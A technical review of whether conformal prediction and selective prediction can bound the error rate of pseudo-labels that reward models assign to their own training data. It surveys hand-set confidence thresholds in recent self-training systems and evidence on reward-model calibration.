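# Conformal and selective-prediction guarantees for reward models that label their own training data

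## Background: preference labels, self-training and conformal prediction

Developers tune chat assistants on human preferences. An annotator reads a prompt with two candidate responses (a preference pair) and marks the better one. A reward model learns from many of these choices to predict which response a person would pick, and developers use its predictions to train the assistant. Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, so developers sometimes let the reward model label new pairs, then retrain it on the labels to which it gives a high probability. They usually choose the cut-off for "high" by hand. Conformal prediction and selective prediction are statistical methods that can compute a cut-off from a modest number of human labels, with a proven limit on how often a given kind of error occurs. How useful that limit is for reward models depends on which error it covers and where the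 data came from.

### Preference pairs and reward models

Most reward models give each response a single number, its score r. To turn two scores into a prediction, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden strength, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j), where p_i and p_j are the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^r gives

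P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model gives A a 77% chance of being the one a person prefers. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the scores so that the responses people chose get high probabilities. Some reward models read both responses together and output the probability directly. The methods below work for those too, since they need only the probability.

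A label is "wrong" here if it differs from the one a human annotator would give, but annotators also disagree with each other. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two people judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the comparisons about helpfulness but only 60% of those about summaries. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that on some tasks no labeller can achieve a very low rate of wrong labels unless it is allowed to skip contentious pairs.

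### The self-training loop

Self-training means training a model on labels that it produced. For a reward model the loop has five steps:

1. Train the reward model on pairs that people have labelled.
2. Run it on new, unlabelled pairs. The response with the higher probability gets the "preferred" mark, which is now a pseudo-label, and that probability serves as the model's confidence.
3. Discard every pair whose confidence falls below a cut-off.
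4. Retrain on the human labels together with the pseudo-labels that passed.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model, and usually with new pairs.

Published systems differ in how they set the cut-off in step 3. Some filter seems necessary, because a wrong pseudo-label becomes a training target and the next model learns the mistake as if a person had endorsed it. There is also some evidence that volume alone does little. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to their starting data and got almost no improvement, while curated additions helped steadily. (Those pairs came from public datasets, so this is evidence about unfiltered labels in general and not about a model's own.)

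The loop is appealing because human labelling is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. At 3,000 a week, labelling their full collection of 40 million pairs by hand would take about 250 years. Harder material takes even longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports an average of 419 seconds for a plain choice between two responses, or fewer than 70 pairs in an eight-hour day.

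Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human preference label costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, and that a machine-made helpfulness example costs about one cent. The one-cent figure includes generating the conversation and both responses as well as judging them, so a reward model that only scores existing pairs should cost even less. In the helpfulness experiments, assistants trained on synthetic pairs made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off or got worse. For two of the three base models, training on $13,000 of human labels eventually gave better results. Banerjee and colleagues think this is probably due to the quality of the synthetic data rather than the size of the budget. If they are right, a filter that reliably removed bad labels would be valuable.

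### Split conformal prediction

Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onward. It takes any predictive model and replaces the single guess with a set of possible answers. The user chooses an error level α, say 0.1, and the set then contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is the coverage. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, leaves the trained model alone and needs only some extra labelled data. The recipe that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give for classification carries over to preference pairs directly:

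1. Set aside n human-labelled pairs that the model never trains on. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each calibration pair an uncertainty score: one minus the probability the model assigned to the label the human chose. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest of the n scores.
4. For a new pair, try each possible label in turn and put it in the set if its score is at most q. In other words, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

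The calibration pairs have to stay out of training because a model tends to fit its training data better than new data. Scores computed on training pairs would be too low, and so would q.

With 500 calibration pairs and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 450.9, so q is the 451st smallest score. Using n instead of n + 1 would give the 450th. The extra one accounts for the new pair, which is ranked alongside the calibration pairs. The correction is trivial at this size but matters for small n. With eight calibration pairs, k is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the rule sets q to infinity and includes every label in every set. A 90% claim needs at least nine calibration pairs.

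*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the proof in full generality. For the split version, assume no two scores tie, and let S be the score the new pair would receive with its true label.

- The set contains the true label exactly when S ≤ q.
- Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when S is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, its own included.
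- If the new pair is exchangeable with the calibration pairs, S is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1.
- So the probability of coverage is k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

Ties can only raise the probability. Without them, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so for 500 pairs it lies between 90% and 90.2%. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is or how the data are distributed, so statisticians call it distribution-free. A useless model still gets valid sets, but they're large or uninformative. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new pairs, so with an unlucky calibration set, coverage will be somewhat below 90%.

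### Exchangeability

The proof depends on its third step, which requires the examples to be exchangeable. A list of examples is exchangeable if shuffling it doesn't change its joint distribution, so every ordering is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but examples can also meet it without being independent.

A developer with a fixed pool of 20,000 unlabelled pairs might pick 500 at random, have annotators label them, and use them to calibrate a reward model for the other 19,500. The draws are exchangeable, even though they are not independent because no pair can be drawn twice, so the coverage guarantee holds for each remaining pair. To save money, the developer might instead reuse 500 labels from last year, when the responses came from an older assistant. The current assistant's responses may be closer in quality and harder to tell apart. If so,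 the new scores will tend to rank near the top, and the probability that a new score is among the k smallest is no longer k / (n + 1). The formula for q still returns a number, so the problem is not visible from the calculation.

### What coverage means with two labels

A preference pair has two possible labels, so a conformal set can be {A}, {B}, {A, B} or empty. Only the single-label sets, {A} and {B}, can be used for training.

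Suppose the 451st smallest calibration score was 0.80. Any label with a probability of at least 0.20 goes into the set. The pair from earlier, at 77% to 23%, gets {A, B}, and a pair at 95% to 5% gets {A}. A pair gets a single label when the model's confidence is above 0.80, and both labels otherwise. For two labels, the conformal recipe therefore amounts to the confidence cut-off that step 3 of the self-training loop was missing, calculated from data rather than chosen by judgement.

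It would be natural to conclude that with 90% coverage about 10% of the single labels are wrong. They are not. A set that holds both labels is always right, so it uses up none of the permitted misses. If 60% of sets hold one label and 40% hold both, all the misses fall on the 60%:

error rate among single-label sets = 10 / 60 ≈ 17%.

A developer who trained on those labels in the belief that one in ten was wrong would in fact be training on one wrong label in six. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the general formula by splitting the misses according to the size of the set. Empty sets always miss and double sets never do, which gives

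error among singles = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets).

Several earlier papers, they point out, had used inconsistent or slightly incorrect versions of this. (In the split version a further correction applies when the calibration set is small.)

The error rate among single-label sets can also be lower than the target allows. When a model is right more than 90% of the time and the user asks for only 90% coverage, q drops below 0.5 and some pairs get no label. If 6% of sets are empty and 94% hold one label, the error rate among the single-label sets is 4/94, or about 4%. With the simple score used here, empty and double sets never occur together, because double sets require q to be at least 0.5 and empty sets require it to be lower. When the target is strict, q will mostly be at least 0.5 for reward models, so some pairs may get both labels but none will get an empty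 set. The strongest model that Liu and colleagues tested against human judgement agreed with it 81% of the time.

Lowering α reduces the error among single-label sets less than one might expect, because a smaller α raises q, and a higher q leaves fewer of these sets. Going from 10% to 6% might cut their share from 60% to 45%, so the error among them would fall only from 10/60, or 17%, to 6/45, or 13%. If a model's confident answers are no more accurate than its less confident ones, this error never falls. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest plotting the estimated error against the share of rejected cases for many values of α and choosing from the curve. This is sensible and needs no labels for the new batch, but the curve is an estimate that the user reads afterwards, which is weaker than a limit fixed in advance.

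The same problem arises whenever a rule selects which cases to examine. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, note that the coverage of prediction sets does not carry over to selected cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe one way to restore 90% coverage among the selected pairs, which is to compute q from only the calibration points that the same rule would have selected. The prediction sets for those pairs may still contain both labels, though, and a training example needs a single label.

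### Selective prediction

The task calls for a rule that either gives one answer or gives none. This is selective prediction (selective classification, when the answers are categories). The model produces a label and a confidence, and it abstains when the confidence is at or below a threshold θ. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, states the goal as finding a θ from calibration data such that

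P(label is wrong, given that confidence > θ) ≤ α.

The quantity on the left is the selective error rate, and the share of pairs above the threshold is the acceptance rate. Much of the literature calls the acceptance rate "coverage", a word that has a different meaning in conformal prediction. Other definitions of the error among accepted labels come with different guarantees.

Papers differ on how far selective prediction is equivalent to conformal prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) links the two by treating an oversized conformal set as a decision to abstain. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) objects that a generic confidence-set problem does not express selective classification well, though it grants that an equivalent version exists for two labels. The objection seems essentially right for pseudo-labels, because a set containing both labels counts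 as a success under conformal coverage but leaves the training pair unlabeled.

Raising q can only add labels to a set, so coverage never falls, and choosing one quantile is enough to control it. Selective error, however, can rise or fall as the confidence threshold rises. Suppose ten pairs pass the threshold and one of them is wrong, an error of 10%. If a higher threshold removes five of the correct pairs, the error doubles to 20%. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error when confidence tracks accuracy, but this is not guaranteed. Angelopoulos notes that the standard conformal method for controlling general losses can fail arbitrarily badly when the loss can move in both directions.

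None of these methods would be necessary if the model's probabilities were exactly right. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow derived the best rule for when to answer and when to abstain in that case. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a smaller loss λ. The expected loss from answering is the probability of being wrong, so the best policy is to answer when that probability is below λ. With λ = 0.1, the model answers when its confidence is above 0.9, and each accepted label has less than a 10% chance of being wrong. But a reward model's confidence is the sigmoid of the difference between two fitted scores, and the fit doesn't ensure that labels with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time.

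## Confidence thresholds in current self-training systems

Published self-training systems for reward models filter their pseudo-labels, usually by confidence. Their developers choose the threshold by judgement or by trying a few values, then report the final model's benchmark scores. They rarely report how many of the accepted labels were wrong, which is what a guarantee would limit.

### Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM)

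In the plainest example, *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran three small models through the self-training loop with a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.8. The models are old now, but the experiment is still a useful reference case. For two of the models, the "unlabelled" data had human labels, which the researchers hid from the method so they could compare self-training with training on every human label.

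Those two models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, read a prompt with both responses and output the letter A or B. The probability of that letter is the model's confidence. The procedure, called SSRM, runs the five-step loop from the previous section for three rounds. A pair passes if the chosen letter has a probability of at least 0.8, and He et al. then treat that choice as certain. Each round restarts training from the original model and makes one pass over the human labels and the accepted pseudo-labels.

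Training restarts from the original model each round because repeated passes over the same data tend to cause overfitting. Each round also relabels the same pool, so a pair can enter the training set in one round and leave it in the next.

The data were about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. Gemma-2B received human labels for a quarter of them (175,000) and Llama3-8B for a sixteenth (43,750). The third model, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters, but its developers had already trained it to compare responses. It received no further human labels and used a separate set of 990,000 pairs.

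The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. "Chat Hard" is one of its four categories, and "average" covers all four.

| Stage | Llama3-8B average | Llama3-8B Chat Hard | Gemma-2B average | Gemma-2B Chat Hard | PairRM average | PairRM Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.99 | 53.29 | 48.34 | 50.00 | 58.03 | 53.29 |
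| Partial human labels | 68.83 | 40.79 | 52.44 | 35.96 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 78.98 | 52.85 | 55.34 | 37.06 | 68.69 | 43.20 |
| Round 2 | 82.78 | 64.04 | 62.24 | 37.06 | 68.98 | 38.38 |
| Round 3 | 84.19 | 59.21 | 62.54 | 35.65 | 70.12 | 42.98 |
| All human labels | 86.21 | 65.35 | 65.76 | 37.50 | – | – |

Self-training closed 88% of the performance gap between reward models trained on partial and full human labels for Llama3-8B, and 76% for Gemma-2B. He et al. also used the Gemma-2B reward model to label training data for an assistant. The assistant's MT-Bench score, as graded by GPT-4, was 1.76 when the reward model labeled the data before self-training and 2.29 when it did so afterward.

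The size of the Llama3-8B gain depends partly on the starting point. With a quarter of the human labels and no self-training, Llama3-8B scored 83.72. He and colleagues started from a sixteenth of the labels because a quarter would have left little room for improvement. In effect, self-training replaced about 131,000 human labels, which would have cost about $170,000 at the $1.30 per label that Banerjee and colleagues estimated.

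On Chat Hard, however, the two smaller models got worse. Gemma-2B fell from 50.00 to 35.65 and PairRM from 53.29 to 42.98, both below chance. He et al. attribute this to length, because the Chat category favours longer answers and Chat Hard favours simpler ones, and a small model struggles to learn both. Pseudo-labels don't seem to explain Gemma-2B's fall. Nearly all of it came from training on human labels, and even the version trained on all of them scored only 37.50. PairRM's result is more worrying, because it trained only on its own labels and lost ten points on Chat Hard while its average rose by twelve. Without a run on human labels for comparison, it's hard to tell whether wrong labels or the choice of data caused this.

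### What a cut-off of 0.8 let through

Pseudo-labelled examples made up 43.5% of Gemma-2B's training set in the first round, 56.9% in the second and 56.5% in the third. These shares differ from the acceptance rates because the training set also contains human-labelled examples. Based on the counts, Gemma-2B accepted about 26% of its unlabelled pool in the first round and 43% in the third.

The change was much larger for Llama3-8B. With the cut-off fixed at 0.8, it accepted 51,400 pairs (8% of the pool) in the first round and 308,000 (47%) in the third. By then it was training on seven pseudo-labels for every human one. The model may have become much better at the task or mostly just more confident, and the acceptance rate doesn't show which.

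He and colleagues say they chose a threshold of 0.8 "to ensure the reliability" of the process. They give no other reason for this value and report no results for others. They say some filter is needed because training on all of a model's own labels would return the same model. They also acknowledge that a weak starting model could produce bad labels and spread its errors, but say the threshold "substantially mitigates this issue". They don't test this claim by removing the threshold or by counting the errors that got past it.

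He et al. do not report the error rate of the labels accepted by their confidence cut-off. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the cut-off would keep that rate to 20% at most. It would have been easy to calculate for Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, because the true labels were available, but the paper instead shows calibration curves for Gemma-2B and a plot of its rising confidence.

### How later systems filter

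Later systems use more elaborate filters. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The model first learns from a million labelled pairs, then goes through three rounds of self-training, each with a new batch of 750,000 unlabelled examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It judges each example several times. The majority verdict becomes the pseudo-label, and a second model writes a rationale for it.

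The next step in Wang and colleagues' method is a quota, although they describe it as a confidence threshold at a "predefined value". According to their training details, they remove overlong and malformed outputs and then keep the 500,000 examples with the highest confidence. The confidence cut-off therefore depends on the batch. If one batch is harder than the last, the 500,000th example will have a lower confidence, and more doubtful labels will enter the training set.

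*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement across training rounds, because confidence in a single round can be misleading, particularly early in training. The reward model judges each pair of responses eight times, and each verdict counts as +1 for response A or −1 for response B. The method adds the average of these eight verdicts to the average of the labels that the same pair received in earlier rounds. The sign of the sum gives the new label, and a pair whose sum is exactly zero gets no label.

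If the model labelled a pair A in the one earlier round and now votes seven to one for B, the current average is −0.75 and the earlier one is +1, so the sum is +0.25 and the label stays A. Only a unanimous vote for B would bring the sum to zero and leave the pair without a label. The rule therefore keeps labels stable but rejects very few doubtful ones.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder version of the task, training a separate reward model for each user and labelling single responses instead of pairs. Scores from ordinary preference training are poorly suited to labelling single responses because only the difference within a pair has a meaning, so a score of 3 on one prompt may mean something quite different from a 3 on another. PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero, which makes scores more comparable across prompts.

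For each user, Xu and colleagues then turn scores into probabilities with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down. They label a response "preferred" if its probability is above a threshold τ, "rejected" if it is below 1 − τ, and leave it unlabelled otherwise. They refit the curve after every pass through the data, on the same labelled pairs that train the model, whereas split conformal prediction would require separate pairs. If the model separates a user's training pairs perfectly, the curve jumps from 0 to 1 and nearly every response gets a label, whatever the value of τ.

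A similar threshold appears in preference optimisation, where the assistant learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and its response probabilities imply a preference. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) start with pairs, some of which are mislabelled, and train a small network to weight each pair so that doubtful ones count for less.

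The method uses the pseudo-labels only to train that weighting network. After a trial update, the assistant judges a batch of pairs without using their recorded labels, and the method keeps the judgements with an implied probability of at least 0.60. It then rewords each prompt by translating it into Chinese and back, and adjusts the weights so that the assistant's preference stays the same on the reworded prompt. A wrong pseudo-label does less direct damage here than in SSRM because the assistant never trains on it as a label, but it can still shift the weights in favour of the wrong pairs.

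### How researchers choose the constants

In each system the researchers set the constants themselves. Xu and colleagues use a τ of 0.9 on one dataset, 0.6 on another and 0.8 on the remaining two, and don't explain the differences. ConsistRM has no numerical cut-off, but Liang and colleagues still chose to use eight votes and to weight the present and the past equally.

Wang and colleagues tested quotas of 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 examples kept per round. Scores on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, peaked at 500,000. They think the smallest set held too little information and the largest too much noise, which seems plausible. But their headline results come from the same two benchmarks, so the reported scores may be slightly inflated.

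Qu and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. They randomly flipped some of the labels and had GPT-5.1 judge how often each assistant's answers beat those of an assistant trained in the standard way. With 20% of labels flipped, 0.60 did best on summaries, winning 61.63% of the time, against 54.63% for 0.55 and 50.88% for 0.70. On dialogue at the same noise level, 0.70 did best, with 68.00% against 65.13% for 0.60. With 30% flipped, all three thresholds were within a quarter of a percentage point of each other on summaries. Qu and colleagues reasonably call 0.60 a "compromise value". Each figure comes from 800 prompts, so a three-point gap could be due to chance, though an eleven-point gap probably isn't. Their main results repeat the 0.60 figures from this comparison, so here too they used the same test to choose the threshold and to evaluate the method.

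### What the papers report about label errors

Unlike the others, Liang and colleagues report the accuracy of their pseudo-labels, which rose from 80.25% at the start of training to 91.50% after 320 steps. They could measure this because HelpSteer3, their source of training pairs, comes with human labels.

Late in training, about 9.5% of the pseudo-labels disagreed with the human ones. When Liang and colleagues removed those pairs and trained again, the average over five benchmarks went from 73.5 to 73.3. Wrong labels at that rate apparently did little harm in this system, though a higher rate might do more. When they dropped the earlier rounds from the labelling rule, the average fell to 70.4. They attribute this to less accurate pseudo-labels but don't say how much less accurate.

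ConsistRM also depends on human labels more than its description as a method "without human annotations" suggests. Before training, Liang and colleagues used human labels to discard every pair that the model had judged correctly eight times out of eight. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to the remaining, harder pairs. A developer with only unlabelled data could neither select pairs this way nor calculate the accuracy.

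The evidence from the other systems is indirect. Xu and colleagues report that their score penalty raised the precision of the most confident tenth of candidate labels by 2.16 points on one dataset, with no clear change on another. These changes don't show how precise the labels were overall within that tenth. Xu and colleagues say they have not yet measured how precision varies between subgroups, and that anyone deploying the method should check.

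Qu and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could compare the network's weights for correct and flipped pairs. With 20% of the summary labels flipped, correct pairs received an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% of the dialogue labels flipped, the averages were nearly equal at 0.52 and 0.50. These averages show how well the network detects bad training labels, but Qu and colleagues report no error rate in the main text for the pseudo-labels that passed the 0.60 threshold.

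GRAM-R² reports only downstream scores. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a similar model trained on the same labelled pairs without self-training. Much of that gain seems to come from the written rationales, since a variant trained on pseudo-labels without them scored 80.4%. Benchmark gains like this are weak evidence about label quality.

### The case for setting thresholds by hand

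A hand-set threshold needs no calibration set, which matters most when labels are scarce. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, the model has to adapt to a new user from nine labelled pairs. A 90% coverage claim needs at least nine pairs for calibration, which would leave none for training.

Hand-set thresholds also often work. With a cut-off that nobody appears to have tuned, SSRM came within about two points of full human labelling for Llama3-8B. The exact value may not matter much. When Xu and colleagues varied τ from 0.5 to 0.9 on one dataset, accuracy changed by only 0.30 points. At 0.5, which effectively switches the filter off, accuracy was 0.19 points lower than at their usual setting.

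A developer can tune the threshold by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best model on a validation set. The strongest argument for this practice is probably that label error matters to the developer only through its effect on the model. A somewhat noisier training set could produce a better model if it is much larger, and a limit on label error doesn't show when that is the case.

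But tuning the threshold takes at least one training run per candidate value, and a single pass over the full SSRM dataset took 128 GPU-hours for Llama3-8B. Qu and colleagues found that the best value can change with the task and the amount of noise. The unlabelled pool can also change. In a test with deliberately corrupted labels, Xu and colleagues gained 3.21 points from unlabelled responses that came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.66 points when the unlabelled responses came entirely from two other models. They didn't measure whether the pseudo-labels had become less accurate or just less useful, and the threshold alone doesn't reveal either problem.

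A developer cannot work out from a hand-set threshold how many accepted labels are wrong. In its last round, Llama3-8B trained on 308,000 pseudo-labels. An error rate of 5% would mean about 15,000 wrong labels, and 20% would mean about 62,000. The published results for that model don't rule out either rate.

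## How well calibrated reward models are

A model's confidence shows how often its labels are wrong only if the model is calibrated, meaning that labels with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Reward models usually miss this standard, by a few percentage points in the best published results and by far more in others. The size of the gap also depends on whose judgement counts as right.

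### What calibration requires

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(label is correct, given that confidence = p) = p.

Ordinary reward-model training pushes the predicted probabilities toward calibration. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response. Suppose the model can't distinguish between 100 pairs, and annotators chose the first response in 80 of them. If the model gives the first response probability p in every pair, its average loss is −0.8 log(p) − 0.2 log(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of 0.50 at p = 0.8. Predicting 0.95 raises the loss to 0.64, because the loss increases more on the 20 pairs where annotators chose the second response than it decreases on the other 80.

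Training would produce calibrated probabilities if the data were unlimited, the model were flexible enough, and new pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. In practice, a large model can fit a small dataset so closely that its score differences become too large, which makes it overconfident on new pairs. Calibration can also fail when the new pairs come from a different source.

Models that give each response a single score have a further problem. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 for each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so A must beat C at 16 to 1, or 94%. If people actually choose A over C only 80% of the time, no set of scores gets all three pairs right. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like this effect in two ranking datasets unrelated to language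 models. A method that predicted each pair separately was well calibrated on pairs, but its calibration became poor when its predictions were converted into one score per item. Models that read both responses together, such as the Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B models in SSRM, don't have this constraint.

A reward model that is calibrated overall can still be miscalibrated on particular kinds of pairs. If half the labels with 0.8 confidence concern code and are right 90% of the time, and the other half concern poetry and are right 70% of the time, the average accuracy is still 80%.

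### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the labelled test pairs into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct labels, ignoring its sign. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

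Here is an invented example with 100 pairs.

| Confidence bin | Pairs | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 29 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20 | 0.95 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%.

Even if a reward model's expected calibration error (ECE) is only 6%, a developer who keeps only the pairs labeled with confidence above 0.9 might expect 5% of the labels to be wrong and get 15%. ECE averages over all confidence levels, while self-training uses only the most confident labels. ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so it doesn't distinguish an overconfident model, whose accepted labels are less accurate than its confidence implies, from an underconfident one, whose labels are more accurate.

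A reward model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still not be useful. If the two responses appear in random order, a model that always gives 50% confidence has an ECE of zero, because it picks the right response half the time. But its confidence is the same for every label, so no threshold can separate the good labels from the bad ones.

### The trap in preference data

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, show that this ordering invalidates the obvious way of computing the ECE, which is to take the model's probability for the first response as its confidence and check whether the model was right. If the chosen response is always first, the model is right exactly when that probability is above 0.5, so every bin above 0.5 has an accuracy of 100% and every bin below has 0%.

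A model that is 80% confident about each of 100 pairs and picks the right response in 80 of them is perfectly calibrated. But it gives the response labeled as chosen a probability of 0.8 in 80 pairs and 0.2 in the other 20. If the pairs are grouped by this probability, accuracy is 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, so the gap between probability and accuracy is 0.2 in both and the ECE is 20%. Only a model that is always right and always certain would score zero.

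One remedy, which Shen and colleagues found in earlier work, is to use the larger of the two probabilities as the confidence. All 100 pairs in the example then have a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 80%. Shen and colleagues instead enter each pair twice, once in each order, and record whether the first response was the chosen one. At 0.8, it was the chosen one in 80 entries and not in the other 20, which is again 80%. The two methods give the same ECE. Doubling the data also fills in the curve below 0.5, but the first method is more convenient for filtering pseudo-labels because the filter uses the larger probability as its confidence.

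### Measurements on reward models

The broadest comparison is *RewardUQ* (2026), which covers four kinds of reward model that output an uncertainty along with each score. Two are ensembles, which use the spread between several scores as the uncertainty. One trains 20 small scoring networks on top of a fixed language model, and the other trains eight lightweight adapters. The third kind scores each response 20 times while randomly switching off parts of the model. The fourth puts a probability distribution over the weights of its final layer. *RewardUQ* trains these models on three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs, starting from language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and tests them on RewardBench with every pair in both orders.

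The expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 10%. This figure is somewhat favourable because the researchers chose only from training settings with an ECE under 5% on validation data. The smaller models gave probabilities close to 0.5 for most pairs and were slightly overconfident on the rest. This is a problem for self-training because it keeps only the pairs on which these models were overconfident.

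These models offer another possible filter. Each one gives an interval for the score of each response, and *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. But this filter also relies on a constant chosen by hand, because the width of the intervals depends on a multiplier that *RewardUQ* sets to 2 for some methods and 0.5 for another.

Shen and colleagues report a larger calibration error for an ordinary reward model. They trained Llama2-7B-chat on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured an ECE of 18.3% on RewardBench. When they flipped 30% of the training labels at random, the ECE fell to 8.6%, and the model kept about 94% of its peak accuracy on UltraFeedback's evaluation set.

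Bad labels can improve calibration by partly cancelling a model's existing overconfidence. If 30% of labels are flipped, a response that people prefer 95% of the time wins only 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of the training comparisons, so the model learns to be less sure of everything. But a model that learned the noisy frequencies exactly would never be more than 70% confident. A cut-off of 0.8 would then reject every label it produced, making the filter useless despite the halved ECE.

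Other training objectives may also improve calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The probability that one response beats another is then the probability that its rating is higher. On RewardBench, the base model, Qwen-2.5-32B, had an ECE of 26.72%. Training on preference pairs with the new objective reduced this to 10.62%. A second version, which also learned from labels marking responses as good, normal or bad, reached 5.18%.

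The researchers measured calibration on the three quality tiers, so these figures don't apply to predictions of which of two responses people prefer. The best model had trained on labels for those same tiers, so its advantage is unsurprising. On the usual pairwise test, it was 88.9% accurate, against 91.3% for the version without tier labels. The base model is a weak comparison because it had no reward training.

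Thies and colleagues studied a larger set of published reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, where a model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake in the last two can make an otherwise good answer completely wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less closely. If so, the same confidence cut-off could produce very different error rates in different subjects.

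A model can also be calibrated about which of several responses is best without being calibrated about pairs. In one of their examples, a model gives each of three items the correct one-in-three chance of coming first, but its probabilities imply that item 1 beats item 2 two thirds of the time, when the true rate is one half.

The largest errors come from process reward models, which grade the steps of a solution as a language model writes it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) treats each grade as the probability that the language model will reach the right answer, and checks it by having the language model finish the solution many times from the same point. For one leading process reward model grading solutions from six language models, the ECE was between 10% and 28% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems similar to the training data, and between 24%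 and 51% on harder problems from the AIME competition. The errors were mostly overestimates. Process reward models predict future success rather than preference, so these results are weak evidence about calibration on preference pairs. The higher error on unfamiliar problems is more relevant, because self-training often moves to new prompts.

In SSRM, by contrast, He and colleagues' Gemma-2B model was under-confident at probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 after training on a quarter of the human labels. After three rounds of self-training, its calibration curve lay closer to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, and the improvement was clearest at high confidence. He and colleagues conclude that higher confidence indicates more accurate pseudo-labels. That seems reasonable for this model, but they report no ECE and show no calibration curves for Llama3-8B or PairRM. Self-training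 treats each accepted label as certain, which tends to raise confidence. This helps a model that starts out under-confident but could make an overconfident one worse calibrated.

### When Bradley-Terry training distorts probabilities

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, showed that training on comparisons can make accurate probabilities inaccurate. They studied a language world model rather than a reward model. It reads a description of a robot about to push a cube and gives a probability for each of 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching its target or falling off the table. They continued its training on comparisons in which a truthful judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had happened. The share of the model's probability on outcomes that never occurred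 in the simulation rose from less than 1% to between 33% and 43%.

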